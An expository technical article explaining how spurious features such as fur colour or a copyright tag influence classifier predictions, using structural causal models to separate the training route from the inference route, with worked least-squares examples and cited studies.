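# How a Spurious Feature Influences a Classifier's Predictions Through Training and Inference

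## What does it mean for a classifier to use a feature?

A classifier is a computer program that assigns each input to one category from a fixed list. Examples include spam filters and programs that sort photographs by the animal in them. The correct category of an input is its label. Developers of modern classifiers gather inputs with known labels instead of writing the sorting rule themselves. A training procedure then adjusts the program's weights, a large set of numbers, until its outputs mostly match those labels. After training, the weights stay fixed. Inference means running the trained program on a new input. The output, called a prediction, is typically a score for each category, and the category with the highest score is the answer.

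*Determining the Relevance of Features for Deep Neural Networks*, by Reimers, Runge and Denzler, describes training and inference as two functions. The training function takes a set of labelled examples and some randomness, because most training procedures make random choices, and returns the weights. The inference function takes one unlabelled input and the weights, and returns a prediction.

Suppose a developer collects 500 photographs of cats and 500 of dogs to build a classifier that tells them apart. Unintentionally, the developer has chosen photographs in which 450 of the cats are dark and 450 of the dogs are light. These numbers are invented, but Penzel and Denzler (2025), in *Towards Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*, trained real classifiers on photographs with fur colour tied to species in this way. The feature of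 interest, written $X$, is a property of the input that an investigator has chosen in order to find out whether it influences the prediction. In this example, $X$ is fur colour.

### Three claims about fur colour

Someone who says that fur colour "matters" to this classifier could mean any of the following.

- Fur colour is associated with the label. In the developer's collection, 90% of dark animals are cats, so knowing the colour helps in guessing the species.
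- Fur colour is associated with the prediction. The classifier outputs "cat" more often for dark animals than for light ones.
- Changing fur colour would change the prediction. Repaint a dark cat light, leave everything else in the photograph alone, and the output moves.

Saying that a classifier uses colour means that changing the colour would change its predictions. An association between colour and the label is a property of the photographs and exists before training. An association between colour and the predictions looks like evidence of use, but it can arise even when the classifier doesn't use colour.

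To see how, it helps to write down where each quantity comes from. A structural causal model does this: it is a set of equations, one per variable, each giving that variable as a function of its direct causes and some independent noise. Call the species $Y$, ear shape $E$ and the prediction $\hat{Y}$. A small model of the cat-and-dog case could run:

- $Y$ is cat or dog with equal chance.
- $X$ is dark for 90% of cats and 10% of dogs.
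- $E$ is pointed for 90% of cats and 10% of dogs, whatever their colour.
- $\hat{Y}$ is "cat" if the ears are pointed and "dog" otherwise.

(Real dogs often have pointed ears. The 90% is there to keep the arithmetic simple.)

Fur colour does not appear in the equation for the prediction, so this classifier does not use it, and changing an animal's fur colour would not change its prediction. The predictions are still correlated with fur colour, because most dark animals are cats and most light animals are dogs. Of the 500 dark animals, the ear rule outputs "cat" for 405 of the 450 cats and 5 of the 50 dogs, or 82% in total. Of the 500 light animals, it outputs "cat" for 45 cats and 45 dogs, or 18%. An investigator who only tabulated colours against outputs might well conclude, mistakenly, that the classifier relies largely on fur colour.

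The gap comes from a confounder, a common cause of two variables that makes them associated even if neither affects the other. Here the confounder is species. Being a cat makes both dark fur and pointed ears likely in this collection, and pointed ears cause the classifier to output "cat". Fur colour is therefore associated with the prediction.

Reimers and colleagues produced the same effect with an actual network. Their noisy images showed either a box or a cross, and seven small pixel patterns occurred in every box and in no cross. They gave the network a single small filter, so that it could respond to only one pattern, and they could tell which one by inspecting the filter. Yet all seven patterns, including the six that were not in the filter, tracked the network's output almost perfectly. The coefficient of determination, which is the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight-line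 fit on the other accounts for, was at least 0.978 for each pattern.

### Intervening and conditioning

An intervention directly tests whether a classifier uses a feature. It sets a variable to a chosen value while leaving the mechanisms that produce the other variables unchanged. In the small model, we replace the equation for $X$ with "$X$ is light" and leave species, ears and the equation for the prediction as they were. In practice, we edit the fur in a photograph and run the same classifier again.

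Changing a feature can change a classifier's prediction without changing the true label. Dyeing a cat does not turn it into a dog, but it can change the prediction if the classifier's weights respond to fur colour. A correlation that is not causal in the world can therefore produce a causal effect inside the classifier.

One can also control for the confounder by looking at each species separately. The ear rule outputs "cat" for 405 of the 450 dark cats and 45 of the 50 light cats, which is 90% of each group. It outputs "cat" for 10% of the dogs of either colour. Once the species is known, fur colour therefore gives no further information about the prediction. Colour and prediction are conditionally independent given the label, although they are strongly associated when the species are pooled. This independence does not hold for a classifier that outputs "cat" exactly when the fur is dark,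 since it outputs "cat" for all of the dark cats and none of the light ones.

That contrast suggests that observation alone might sometimes reveal what an intervention would, and Reimers and colleagues build a test on it. But the test relies on the assumed model, in which species is the only common cause of colour and prediction. Without such assumptions, data about associations virtually always leave questions about interventions undetermined, according to a theorem in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, which develops the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ranking of causal questions.

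When we say that a classifier uses a feature, we need to specify whether "prediction" means the score or the category, since a change of colour may lower the score for "cat" from 0.9 to 0.7 while the predicted category stays "cat". We also need to specify whether the claim is about one photograph or the classifier in general. Penzel and Denzler stress that a feature with an effect overall may have none on a particular input, for instance because something in the picture hides it.

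### Core and spurious features

In the invented collection, ears and fur colour predict the species equally well. A classifier that uses ears is preferable because we expect most cats in other photographs to have cat-shaped ears, but not necessarily dark fur. A core feature is one whose relation to the label should hold wherever the classifier is used. A spurious feature is associated with the label in the training data, but that association need not hold elsewhere.

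*DDB (2025)* gives an example from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs that researchers use to train classifiers for blond hair. Hair colour is the core feature. Gender and hair length are spurious, since most of the blond people in the collection are women with long hair. The paper also describes core features as those that causally determine the label. That description fits hair colour, because the label just records the feature, but it fits less well for cats, because having cat ears does not cause an animal to be a cat.

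Training-set statistics also cannot identify which features are spurious. *UNMASK (2026)*, which concerns text classifiers, counts an attribute $a$ as spuriously correlated with a label $y$ when $P(Y=y \mid A=a) \neq P(Y=y)$ in the training data. Dark fur meets this condition because the chance of a cat is 0.9 given dark fur and 0.5 overall, but pointed ears meet it with the same numbers. The inequality detects association, and we need knowledge of cats to judge that the association with pointed ears will hold outside the training data and the one with dark fur will not. More usefully, *UNMASK* distinguishes the attributes correlated with the label from the possibly smaller set that the trained model relies on. A spurious feature in that smaller set is called a shortcut feature, a term with several competing formal definitions.

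In statistics, a "spurious" correlation is a non-causal one, produced by chance or by a third variable. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, give the example of tidal range and brightness at night, which rise and fall together because both depend on the phase of the moon. This correlation is spurious in the statistical sense but stable enough to predict tides. Only 4% of the 287 machine-learning papers they reviewed on spurious correlation used a causal definition. The most common concern, in 44%, was whether a correlation generalises to new data, which is also the concern of the definition above. Relevance to the task was a concern in 36% (a paper could fall into several categories).

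### What test accuracy leaves open

The standard way to test a classifier is to split the data at random, train on one part and measure accuracy on the rest. Because the split is random, both parts share the same quirks. If 90% of the cats in the training part are dark, about 90% of the cats in the held-out part will be dark too.

For the two cat-and-dog rules, the model gives these expected figures:

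| | Ear rule | Colour rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy, held-out photographs from the same source | 90% | 90% |
| Accuracy, half of each species dark | 90% | 50% |
| Accuracy, 90% of cats light and 90% of dogs dark | 90% | 10% |
| Predictions that change when the fur changes colour | none | all |

Developers ordinarily measure the top row, which is identical for a classifier that uses only ears and one that uses only fur. They could infer a little more from a higher score, because fur colour alone cannot get past 90% here. A classifier scoring 97% must be using something else, though it could be using colour as well.

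Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. The network could therefore have told them apart by shape, by the number of white pixels (moons are smaller), or by location. It did well on new pictures from the same source but no better than random guessing on pictures where location no longer matched the category, so it had been using location.

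Reliance on a spurious feature is harder to detect with the stars and moons than with the cats and dogs. The held-out cats include some light ones, and the colour rule misclassifies all of them, so a developer who broke the accuracy down by colour would notice. The stars include no such exceptions, so a similar breakdown would not reveal the problem. Even with the cats, someone has to think of fur colour and record it first, which is difficult for a cue that nobody has spotted.

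### The horse classifier

The standard example in machine learning is the story of a military tank detector that turned out to respond to the weather in its training photographs. *How to avoid machine learning pitfalls (2021)* presents this story as legend. Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015) documented a case in *Analyzing Classifiers*, with published images and scores.

They compared a deep neural network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that condenses small patches of an image into a statistical summary and applies a linear rule to it. They used PASCAL VOC 2007, a widely used benchmark of 9,963 photographs covering 20 kinds of object, and measured average precision, which is how well a classifier ranks pictures containing an object above those without it. The network scored about 25 percentage points higher on sheep, but the two were nearly level on horses, at 81.60% for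 the network and 80.45% for the Fisher vector classifier. Judged by these scores alone, both had become about equally good at recognising horses.

Bach and colleagues then applied layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides a classifier's output score among the pixels of the image. Most of the network's score fell on the horse, while nearly all of the Fisher vector classifier's score fell on the bottom left corner, where there was a copyright tag.

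A heatmap of this kind is suggestive, but editing the image is better evidence. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, removed the tag from a horse photograph, and the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised a horse. They pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, and the classifier's output became "horse". Removing the tag made virtually no difference to the neural network. (Clever Hans, in the title, was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic and was in fact responding to the people around him.)

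About a fifth of the horse photographs in both the training and test sets carried such a tag, so using it improved the classifier's benchmark score. The artefact went unnoticed for almost a decade. The tag cannot fully explain an 80% score, because most horse photographs had none. When Lapuschkin and colleagues grouped the heatmaps for horse images by similarity, they found other patterns, including one centred on the horse and rider and one on the wooden hurdles of show jumping.

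### In the new photograph and in the training photographs

The tag appeared in both the test picture and the pictures used to train the weights. Fur colour can also matter in both places. In the inference route, the fur colour in a new photograph affects the prediction if the fixed weights respond to it. For example, under the colour rule, repainting a dark cat light changes the prediction from "cat" to "dog".

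The colours in the training photographs affect predictions by helping to set the weights, which is the training route. If the developer had collected 250 dark and 250 light animals of each species, dark fur would not have predicted the label, and training might have produced something like the ear rule instead. The prediction for a light cat could then have changed from "dog" to "cat" without changing any pixel of its photograph. Editing the horse pictures tested only the inference route, because it left the weights unchanged. Measuring the effect of the tags in the training set would require changing that set and training again.

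## How do data, weights, features and predictions form one causal graph?

In the graph of a structural causal model, each variable is a node, and an arrow runs from A to B if the equation for B takes A as an input. Reimers and colleagues applied this rule to the whole process of building and running a classifier, including data collection. In the resulting graph, asking whether fur colour influences the prediction means asking whether one particular arrow exists.

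### Training and inference as equations

The training function $T$ and the inference function $F$ supply the first two equations:

$$W = T(TS, \omega), \qquad P = F(I, W).$$

Here $TS$ is the training set, $\omega$ is random noise, $W$ is the weights, $I$ is one new input and $P$ is the prediction, called $\hat{Y}$ above. For a neural network, the noise covers the random starting weights and the random grouping of examples into batches.

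The equations give an arrow from $TS$ to $W$ and arrows from $W$ and $I$ to $P$. We can be most sure of these arrows in the graph because they describe programs, and we know a program's inputs. For the same reason, no hidden confounder can link $W$ or $P$ to anything else, as Reimers (2023) points out in his doctoral thesis, *Understanding Deep Learning*.

A nearest-neighbour classifier is the clearest example of how training data affects a prediction through $W$. It gives a new photograph the label of the most similar training photograph, so its "weights" are the stored training set. A neural network condenses the examples into numbers that are much harder to interpret, but $W$ has the same place in the graph.

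### The ground truth and the features

A photograph has many properties, so Reimers and colleagues replace $I$ with two nodes: the feature of interest $X$ and the set $\bar{X}$ of all features "independent of X".

The thesis states more clearly that a feature belongs to $\bar{X}$ if calculating it from the image does not involve $X$. If $X$ is the red value of the top left pixel, that pixel's green and blue values are in $\bar{X}$, but the sum of all three is not. In the cat photographs, ear shape would be in $\bar{X}$, but the average brightness of the whole picture would not, since the fur contributes to it. Features in $\bar{X}$ need not be statistically independent of $X$ in the data. In the box-and-cross images, the seven pixel patterns always occur together, yet six of them belong to $\bar{X}$ when the seventh is $X$.

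The remaining node is the ground truth, $GT$, which stands for the distribution that examples with a given label come from. It has three arrows:

- $GT \to TS$, because the developer draws the training photographs from these distributions.
- $GT \to X$, because a new cat from a source of mostly dark cats is probably dark.
- $GT \to \bar{X}$, because the same cat probably has pointed ears.

Selection can produce the association represented by the arrow from $GT$ to $X$, even if species has no biological effect on fur colour. Chaibub Neto, Tummalacherla and colleagues (2019), in *Causality-based tests to detect the influence of confounders*, studied classifiers that detect Parkinson's disease from phone recordings of how people walk. Younger people and people with the disease are both more likely to enrol in such a study, so age and disease are associated among the participants in a way that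 biology alone would not produce. A developer who happens to pick dark cats and light dogs similarly creates an association between species and fur colour in the dataset.

The missing arrows also need justification. $P$ cannot affect $X$, because the program computes the prediction after the photograph exists. The training set and the new photograph do not affect each other, because they are drawn separately. Reimers also argues that there is no arrow between $X$ and $\bar{X}$, since changing one does not automatically change the other, and that their only common cause is $GT$.

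The claim about common causes is the weakest part of the construction. A Siamese cat has pale fur and large pointed ears because of its breed, so colour and ear shape can be correlated even among cats. The graph omits breed as a confounder, which matters for the observational test that Reimers and colleagues derive from it.

The only arrow left to settle is $X \to P$.

### Paths between the feature and the prediction

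A path is any unbroken sequence of arrows between two nodes, whichever way the arrows point. The graph has up to three between $X$ and $P$:

- $X \to P$, the direct arrow, if it exists.
- $X \leftarrow GT \to \bar{X} \to P$, the path through the other features.
- $X \leftarrow GT \to TS \to W \to P$, the path through the training set.

A rule called d-separation determines which paths can carry an association. Conditioning on $B$ (holding it constant) blocks the paths $A \to B \to C$ and $A \leftarrow B \to C$. The path $A \to B \leftarrow C$, where two arrows meet at $B$, is instead blocked until we condition on $B$ or on something $B$ affects. Enrolment in the Parkinson's study is a node of this second kind, because age and disease both affect it. None of the three paths above contains such a node, so all three are open before we condition on anything.

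Suppose we train one network and run it on many test photographs. $W$ is the same for every photograph, so it cannot correlate with anything, and the path through the training set is blocked. The path through the other features stays open. This path linked fur colour to the ear rule's predictions even though there was no direct arrow between them. If there is also a direct arrow, the association between fur colour and the predictions mixes its effect with that of the open path.

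A linear example in Chaibub Neto, Snyder and colleagues (2020), in *Stable predictions for health related anticausal prediction tasks affected by selection biases*, shows the same thing algebraically. Suppose that disease $Y$ and age $C$ both affect a measurement of walking, $V = aY + bC + U$, where $U$ is independent noise. A trained model predicts $P = \hat{w}V$. Across the test patients $\hat{w}$ is a constant, so the covariance of prediction and disease, which measures how far the two vary together, is

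$$\mathrm{Cov}(P, Y) = \hat{w}\,[\,a\,\mathrm{Var}(Y) + b\,\mathrm{Cov}(C, Y)\,].$$

The last term depends on how age and disease are associated among the test patients. Balancing the ages in the training data changes $\hat{w}$ but does not remove that term. When the researchers reversed the association between age and Parkinson's disease in a test set, methods that corrected only the training data lost considerably more performance than one that also subtracted the estimated effect of age from the test measurements.

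### When the training-set path carries association

The path through the training set can carry association only if $W$ varies. Even then, $GT$ complicates the graph because it represents two different things. The training set depends on both the cat and dog distributions, whereas a new photograph depends on the distribution for its own label. The thesis separates the two cases in its equations by first sampling a label and then sampling an image from that label's distribution, but the graph represents both with a single node, renamed $P_L$, the distribution for label $L$.

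Knowing that a new animal is a cat doesn't help us predict which photographs the developer collected last year. The path through the training set can therefore carry an association only if the photographs come from sources that differ. Retraining the network many times with a single source doesn't create one.

Two hypothetical animal shelters each train a classifier and test it on their own animals. At shelter A, 80% of the animals are cats and 80% of each species are dark. At shelter B, both figures are 20%. Each classifier learns only which species is more common at its shelter and always predicts it, so neither uses colour.

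If we pool equal numbers of animals from the two shelters, 80% of the dark animals get the output "cat", against 20% of the light ones. Within either shelter, colour and output are not associated. The association in the pooled data remains if we look only at cats, where 94% of the dark ones get "cat" and only 50% of the light ones do. Reimers treats conditioning on the label as equivalent to conditioning on the distribution, which works for one trained network and one source of data but fails here. Holding $W$ constant, unlike conditioning on the label, blocks the path.

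### Two nodes for one feature

In this graph, $X$ is the fur colour in the new photograph. It cannot affect the weights, because training ended before the classifier received that photograph. The fur colours in the training photographs are part of $TS$, along with everything else about those photographs, so the training route has no separate node to start from.

We can fix this by giving the feature two nodes. $X_{\text{train}}$ is the list of fur colours in the training photographs, and $X_{\text{new}}$ is the fur colour in the new photograph. In the drawing below, "rest" stands for the other features $\bar{X}$, and the dashed line is the arrow in question. To keep the drawing readable, we left out the noise terms and the training labels, which are also part of $TS$.

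```
       +--> X_train --------+
       |                    v
       +--> rest_train ---> TS ---> W
       |                            |
  GT --+                            |
       |                            v
       +--> rest_new -------------> P
       |                            ^
       +--> X_new - - - - - - - - - +
```

The training route is $X_{\text{train}} \to TS \to W \to P$, and the inference route is $X_{\text{new}} \to P$. The colour nodes $X_{\text{train}}$ and $X_{\text{new}}$ represent the same property in different photographs. Neither affects the other, and any association between them comes from their shared source.

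Retraining on recoloured photographs intervenes on $X_{\text{train}}$, and repainting the new cat intervenes on $X_{\text{new}}$. (The next section puts numbers on both.)

The drawing also shows why the training route is easy to overlook. $X_{\text{train}}$ is the same for every test photograph, so it can have a large effect on every prediction without correlating with any of them. Even ten thousand predictions from one network don't show what a differently trained network would have output.

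The thesis comes close to this version without drawing it. Its equation for the training set is

$$TS = ((l_1, \{X_1, \bar{X}_1\}), \ldots, (l_m, \{X_m, \bar{X}_m\})),$$

where $l_i$ is the label of the $i$-th of $m$ training examples. Each training example thus has its own feature value, but the graph has only one $X$ node, which belongs to the new input.

In their 2019 Parkinson's paper, Chaibub Neto and colleagues draw training and test variables separately. They write the trained model as $M = g_1(Y_{tr}, X_{tr})$ and the predicted scores as $g_2(M, X_{ts})$, where "tr" and "ts" mark the training and test data. Their $X$ is the whole set of walking measurements, so drawing a single chosen feature twice, once for training and once for testing, is a small extension of their diagram. Age, the variable whose influence they want to detect, is not an input to the model and affects the scores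 by changing how people walk. For the statistical tests, they reduce the diagram to age, disease and score in the test set, which leaves out the trained model.

### The weights decide whether the arrow exists

A classifier might compute a score $s = w_E E + w_X X$ from ear shape $E$ and fur colour $X$. If training sets $w_X$ to zero, changing the colour does not affect the score, so the graph has no arrow from $X$ to the prediction $P$. If training sets $w_X$ to any other value, the same program computes a score that depends on the colour.

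Reimers writes the two possibilities as different inference functions, $F(W, \{X\} \cup \bar{X})$ and $F(W, \bar{X})$. This is a little misleading for a neural network, which takes in the whole image either way. While $W$ can still vary, the arrow from $X$ to the prediction belongs in the graph if some possible weights would make the prediction respond to $X$. After training, we can check whether the function with the trained weights still depends on $X$. In the box-and-cross network, training determined which of the seven patterns had an arrow to the prediction.

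One could also leave $W$ out of the graph and build it into the mechanism. *Learning Individually Fair Classifier with Path-Specific Causal-Effect Constraint* (2020) uses the classifier $h_\theta$ as the equation for the prediction, with the weights $\theta$ as a parameter. Each trained network then has its own causal model. This is convenient for studying one finished classifier, but the graph no longer includes the path through training.

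An arrow from a feature to the output also shows only that the feature has an effect, not whether the effect is large enough to change the predicted class. Penzel and Denzler trained the same type of network on three versions of a cat-and-dog collection: the original, one with only dark cats and light dogs, and one with the reverse. They then darkened the fur of a dog in a test photograph step by step. The average change in output per step was 0.0099 for the network trained on the original photographs, and 0.0109 and 0.0110 for the other two. All three effects were statistically significant, so all three networks have the arrow, even though the original training data had no imposed link between colour and species. The predicted class changed only for the two networks trained on biased data.

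### How other published graphs differ

In Penzel and Denzler's own graph, the input is a possibly infinite collection of properties, which may cause one another or merely correlate. The label $Y$ is one of these properties, and the graph has no separate ground truth and no set of features defined as independent of $X$. $Y$ affects the training data, which determine the weights. It also links to the prediction at inference, because the network's purpose is to extract the label from the input. In the 2020 graph, by contrast, the species of a new animal can affect $P$ only through features such as ears and fur.

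Treating the label as a property of the input is natural for cats and dogs, since the species is visible, but more awkward for a biopsy result, which the photograph may not reveal. The advantage of their graph is that it allows properties such as colour and breed to be correlated, which the 2020 graph excludes by assumption. The drawback is that an effect of $X$ may then pass through other properties that $X$ influences.

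Chen and Bhatia (2025), in *Modeling and Discovering Direct Causes for Predictive Models*, simplify the graph further. Their "predictive graph" lets features share hidden common causes, but the only possible link between a feature and the prediction is an arrow from the feature to the prediction. A feature is a direct cause of the prediction if changing it while holding every other feature fixed changes the distribution of predictions. In one example, a model predicts a patient's symptom from age, disease and prescription. In the patient's causal graph, changing the prescription does not affect the symptom, but it can change the *predicted* symptom because the prescription is an input to the model.

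| Graph | Training data | Weights | Relations among the input's features |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reimers and colleagues | one node | a node | associated only through the ground truth |
| Chaibub Neto and colleagues (2019) | separate training features and labels | a node, the trained model | disease and age both affect the measurements |
| Penzel and Denzler | one node | parameters fitted to the training data | may cause one another or correlate |
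| Chen and Bhatia | absent | absent | causal links and hidden common causes allowed |

Chen and Bhatia's definition works well for a table with a few columns, where we can change the prescription and keep the age. It is harder to apply to a photograph, because nobody can change a photograph's average brightness while holding all its other properties constant.

### What counts as the feature

That difficulty affects all of these graphs when the input is an image. Fur colour and the prediction are both functions of the same pixels, so the arrow $X \to P$ is shorthand for saying that the classifier's output depends on the image at least partly through a property $X$, which we have to define exactly.

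Reimers gives the example of a classifier that separates American crows from fish crows, possibly by the water in the background. An investigator could measure "water" by comparing the whole image with a plain blue one, or by comparing only the bottom halves. A person could also label the images by hand, or a small auxiliary classifier could estimate the labels. These four measurements are different variables. The hand labels may contain information that is not in the image, such as a river the photographer remembers behind the camera, and no image classifier can respond to that information.

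*Visual Causal Feature Learning* (2014) instead defines causal features by their effects. It groups images by how likely some outcome is, such as a neuron firing, when an experimenter presents each image, and treats an image's group as its causal feature. For a trained classifier, this would mean grouping images by the score the classifier gives them. The grouping would be exact, but it would only reproduce the classifier's function and wouldn't show whether fur colour affects the score.

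Even a precisely defined feature is identifiable only up to an invertible transformation, meaning one that we can undo without losing information. Suppose the classifier computes $f(X)$, and let $g$ be any invertible function. If we define $Z = g(X)$, then

$$f(X) = f(g^{-1}(Z)),$$

so the same classifier is equally a function of $Z$. Reimers and colleagues use $g = \exp$ as an example: $f(X)$ and $f(\log(\exp(X)))$ are the same function, so nothing can determine whether the classifier uses $X$ or $\exp(X)$. Likewise, a classifier that uses the lightness of fur also uses its darkness. Editing the photograph would not help, because any edit that sets one sets the other.

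This ambiguity doesn't affect the answer to whether $X$ influences the output, but it changes the measured size of that influence. The output generally changes by a different amount per unit of $X$ than per unit of $\exp(X)$, so a score like Penzel and Denzler's depends on the scale the investigator uses to space the steps.

Features that overlap without being interchangeable cause more trouble. If a classifier uses $x$, then the pair $(x, y)$ also counts as relevant because it contains $x$. Reimers and colleagues consider this desirable. The thesis discusses the harder case of an object's height and volume, which differ but correlate in almost any collection of objects. A classifier that uses only volume will appear to use height as well. Reimers suggests replacing height $h$ with $h - E(h \mid v)$, the difference between an object's height and the average height of objects with the same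 volume $v$. The question then becomes whether height matters beyond what volume already reveals.

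## How does influence through training differ from influence at inference?

Both effects are differences between two predictions. For the inference effect, we keep the trained weights $w$ and the rest of the photograph $\bar{x}$, and change the feature in the new input from $x$ to $x'$:

$$\Delta_{\text{inference}} = F(x', \bar{x}, w) - F(x, \bar{x}, w).$$

For the training effect, we keep the new input $I$, change the feature's pattern in the training set so that $TS$ becomes $TS'$, train again, and compare:

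$$\Delta_{\text{training}} = E_\omega[F(I, T(TS', \omega))] - E_\omega[F(I, T(TS, \omega))].$$

$F$ and $T$ are the inference and training functions of Reimers and colleagues, and $E_\omega$ is an average over the randomness of training. The inference effect does not require this average because the weights are already fixed.

The feature's "pattern" is how it correlates with the labels and the other features across the training set. Ideally, $TS'$ differs from $TS$ only in this pattern. Recolouring the same 1,000 photographs so that half of each species is dark comes close to this. New photographs may also differ in breed and background, and the retrained network may respond to those differences too.

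### A worked example by least squares

A classifier with two weights is enough to show both effects. Let the label $y$ be $+1$ for a cat and $-1$ for a dog, with equal probability. The core feature is an ear measurement $c = y + n$, where $n$ is independent noise with mean 0 and variance 1. The spurious feature $s$ is $+1$ for dark fur and $-1$ for light fur. Fur colour matches species with probability $(1+r)/2$, where $r = E[sy]$, so $r = 0.8$ corresponds to the collection in which 90% of cats are dark and 90% of dogs are light. Given the species, $c$ and $s$ are independent.

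The classifier computes a score $w_c c + w_s s$ and answers "cat" if the score is positive. Least squares chooses the weights that minimise the average of $(y - w_c c - w_s s)^2$. With a very large training set, setting the two derivatives to zero gives

$$w_c E[c^2] + w_s E[cs] = E[cy], \qquad w_c E[cs] + w_s E[s^2] = E[sy].$$

Here $E[c^2] = 2$ (1 from the label and 1 from the noise), $E[s^2] = 1$ and $E[cy] = 1$. The noise in $c$ is unrelated to colour, so $E[cs] = E[ys] = r$. The equations become

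$$2w_c + r w_s = 1, \qquad r w_c + w_s = r.$$

The second gives $w_s = r(1 - w_c)$. Substituting this into the first gives

$$w_c = \frac{1 - r^2}{2 - r^2}, \qquad w_s = \frac{r}{2 - r^2}.$$

If colour and species are unrelated in the training data, $r = 0$ and the weights are 0.5 for ears and 0 for colour. If $r = 0.8$, the weights are about 0.265 for ears and 0.588 for colour. The ear weight falls because colour already provides much of the information about the label that the ear measurement provides.

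For a new cat with $c = 1$ in a photograph that hides its colour ($s = 0$), the first model outputs 0.5 and the second outputs 0.265. The training data have changed the prediction for an input without the cue. If the photograph instead shows light fur ($s = -1$), the first model still outputs 0.5, but the second outputs $0.265 - 0.588 \approx -0.32$ and misclassifies the cat as a dog.

These weights depend on the ear noise as well as on $r$. If the noise has variance $v$ instead of 1, the same algebra gives $w_s = rv/(1 + v - r^2)$. With $r = 0.8$, cutting the variance from 1 to 0.1 reduces the colour weight from 0.588 to about 0.17. With no noise, the colour weight is zero because the ear measurement equals the label.

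*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2025) studies a case where the core feature generates a noisy label, and the spurious feature is related to the label only through the core feature. Averaged over the label noise, plain least squares gives the spurious feature no weight. Adding regularisation, a penalty on large weights, makes the regression rely on the spurious feature. In the cat example, by contrast, the ear measurement is a noisy reading of the label, so colour carries extra information about species and least squares uses it even without a penalty.

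### Weights as a mediator and as a modifier

The training data affect predictions only through the weights, because $F$ takes nothing else from training. The weights are therefore a mediator, a variable through which a cause acts. If we save a network's weights and then recolour or delete every training photograph, its predictions stay the same. In the terms of *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013), the effect of the training data is entirely indirect. The data have no controlled direct effect, meaning no effect that remains when we hold the intermediate variables fixed.

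The weights are an effect modifier for colour in the new photograph, meaning that the size of colour's effect on the score depends on them. Changing $s$ from 0 to $-1$ changes the score by $-w_s$, which is 0 for the model trained on balanced data and $-0.588$ for the other. The weights do not mediate this effect, because the colour in the new photograph cannot change them.

Penzel and Denzler measured this dependence in networks that classify skin lesions. In the biased training data, half of the images of benign moles contained colourful patches, and in the unbiased data none did. They then blended such patches into images of melanoma. The average change in output per blending step was 0.00531 for a ResNet18 network trained on the biased data and 0.00061 for one trained on the unbiased data. The biased version responded more strongly in all four network designs they tried.

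Pearl has a medical example with a similar structure. A patient takes aspirin only when treated, and the treatment works only with aspirin. If we hold aspirin at its untreated level of zero, the treatment does nothing, but if we supply aspirin, it works. So we can't give a single effect for the treatment without stating the aspirin level, just as we can't give a single inference effect for fur colour without stating the weights.

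Epidemiologists who study early and late exposures distinguish interaction from effect modification. *Incorporating concepts and methods from causal inference into life course epidemiology* illustrates the difference with the effects of childhood and adult nutrition on the risk of diabetes. Interaction means that the effect of changing adult nutrition depends on the level at which we *set* childhood nutrition. Effect modification, in this stricter usage, means that the effect of changing adult nutrition differs between people who in fact had different childhood nutrition.

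We can test for an interaction by training two networks on collections that we recoloured ourselves. If we instead download two networks that other people trained and recolour only the test photographs, we can show effect modification. The downloaded networks may also differ in design or in the breeds they were trained on, so a difference in their response to colour does not necessarily come from the colours in their training data.

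### The two-by-two design

To separate the routes, an investigator crosses two kinds of training data with two kinds of test input. The scores below are for the same animal, with $c = 1$:

| Training data | Colour hidden ($s = 0$) | Light fur ($s = -1$) | Inference effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No association ($r = 0$) | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 |
| Association ($r = 0.8$) | 0.265 | −0.324 | −0.588 |
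| Training effect | −0.235 | −0.824 | |

Comparing two scores in the same row gives the inference effect for one set of weights. Comparing two scores in the same column gives the training effect for one input. Each effect has two values, and an experiment that fills only one row or one column measures only one of the four.

The effect of changing both the training data and the test photograph need not equal the sum of their separate effects. Changing only the fur in the test photograph leaves the top left score unchanged, changing only the training data lowers it by 0.235, and changing both lowers it by 0.824. The remaining 0.588 is the interaction, which arises because the model multiplies $w_s$, which training sets, by $s$, which the test photograph sets. In this model, the interaction always equals the change in $w_s$ times the change in $s$.

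We therefore can't attribute a unique share of the 0.824 to training, because the split depends on which change we make first. If we change the training data first, the two steps are $-0.235$ and $-0.588$. If we change the fur first, they are 0 and $-0.824$. For the same reason, *Guide to Decomposition of Causal Effects Into Mediation, Interaction, and Direct Effects*, written for clinical researchers, warns against analysing mediation and interaction separately when one variable is involved in both.

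Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, filled in all four cells for a language model that could search the web or run Python code. Its output is a choice of tool rather than a label, but the design carries over. They trained the model by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, on 500 factual questions and 500 mathematics problems. In one version, every factual question began with a line resembling a source tag from a web index. They then gave the model school mathematics problems, for which searching the web is no help, with and without the tag. These are the rates at which it searched:

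| Training data | Test problems without the tag | Test problems with the tag |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No tags | 0.1% | 1.5% |
| Tag on every factual question | 0.9% | 40.1% |

Adding the tag only in training raises the rate by 0.8 percentage points, and adding it only at test time raises it by 1.4. Adding it at both stages raises the rate by 40 points, so nearly all of the influence comes from the interaction between the two. Someone who tested the model trained with the tag only on untagged problems would have seen almost nothing unusual.

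The "clean" row can refer to two kinds of training data. In the least-squares example, the clean data contain equal numbers of dark and light animals of each species, which shows that colour does not predict species. In Yang and colleagues' clean data, the tag never appears. If $s$ were 0 in every training example, the second least-squares equation would become $0 = 0$, and any value of $w_s$ would fit equally well. The classifier's response to the cue would then depend on its starting weights or on earlier training. An investigator who wants to measure the effect of the *association* should therefore keep the cue in the clean data but remove its correlation with the label.

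A classifier can treat the absence of a cue as evidence. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) trained a network to tell sheep from cows after adding a red square to the corner of the training images of sheep. The test images had no squares, and the network often misclassified sheep as cows. Grad-CAM, a standard heatmap method, mostly highlighted the sheep, since there was no square to highlight. Bacha and George then found that the training images that most influenced the prediction were of sheep with squares, and that the influence within those images came largely from the square.

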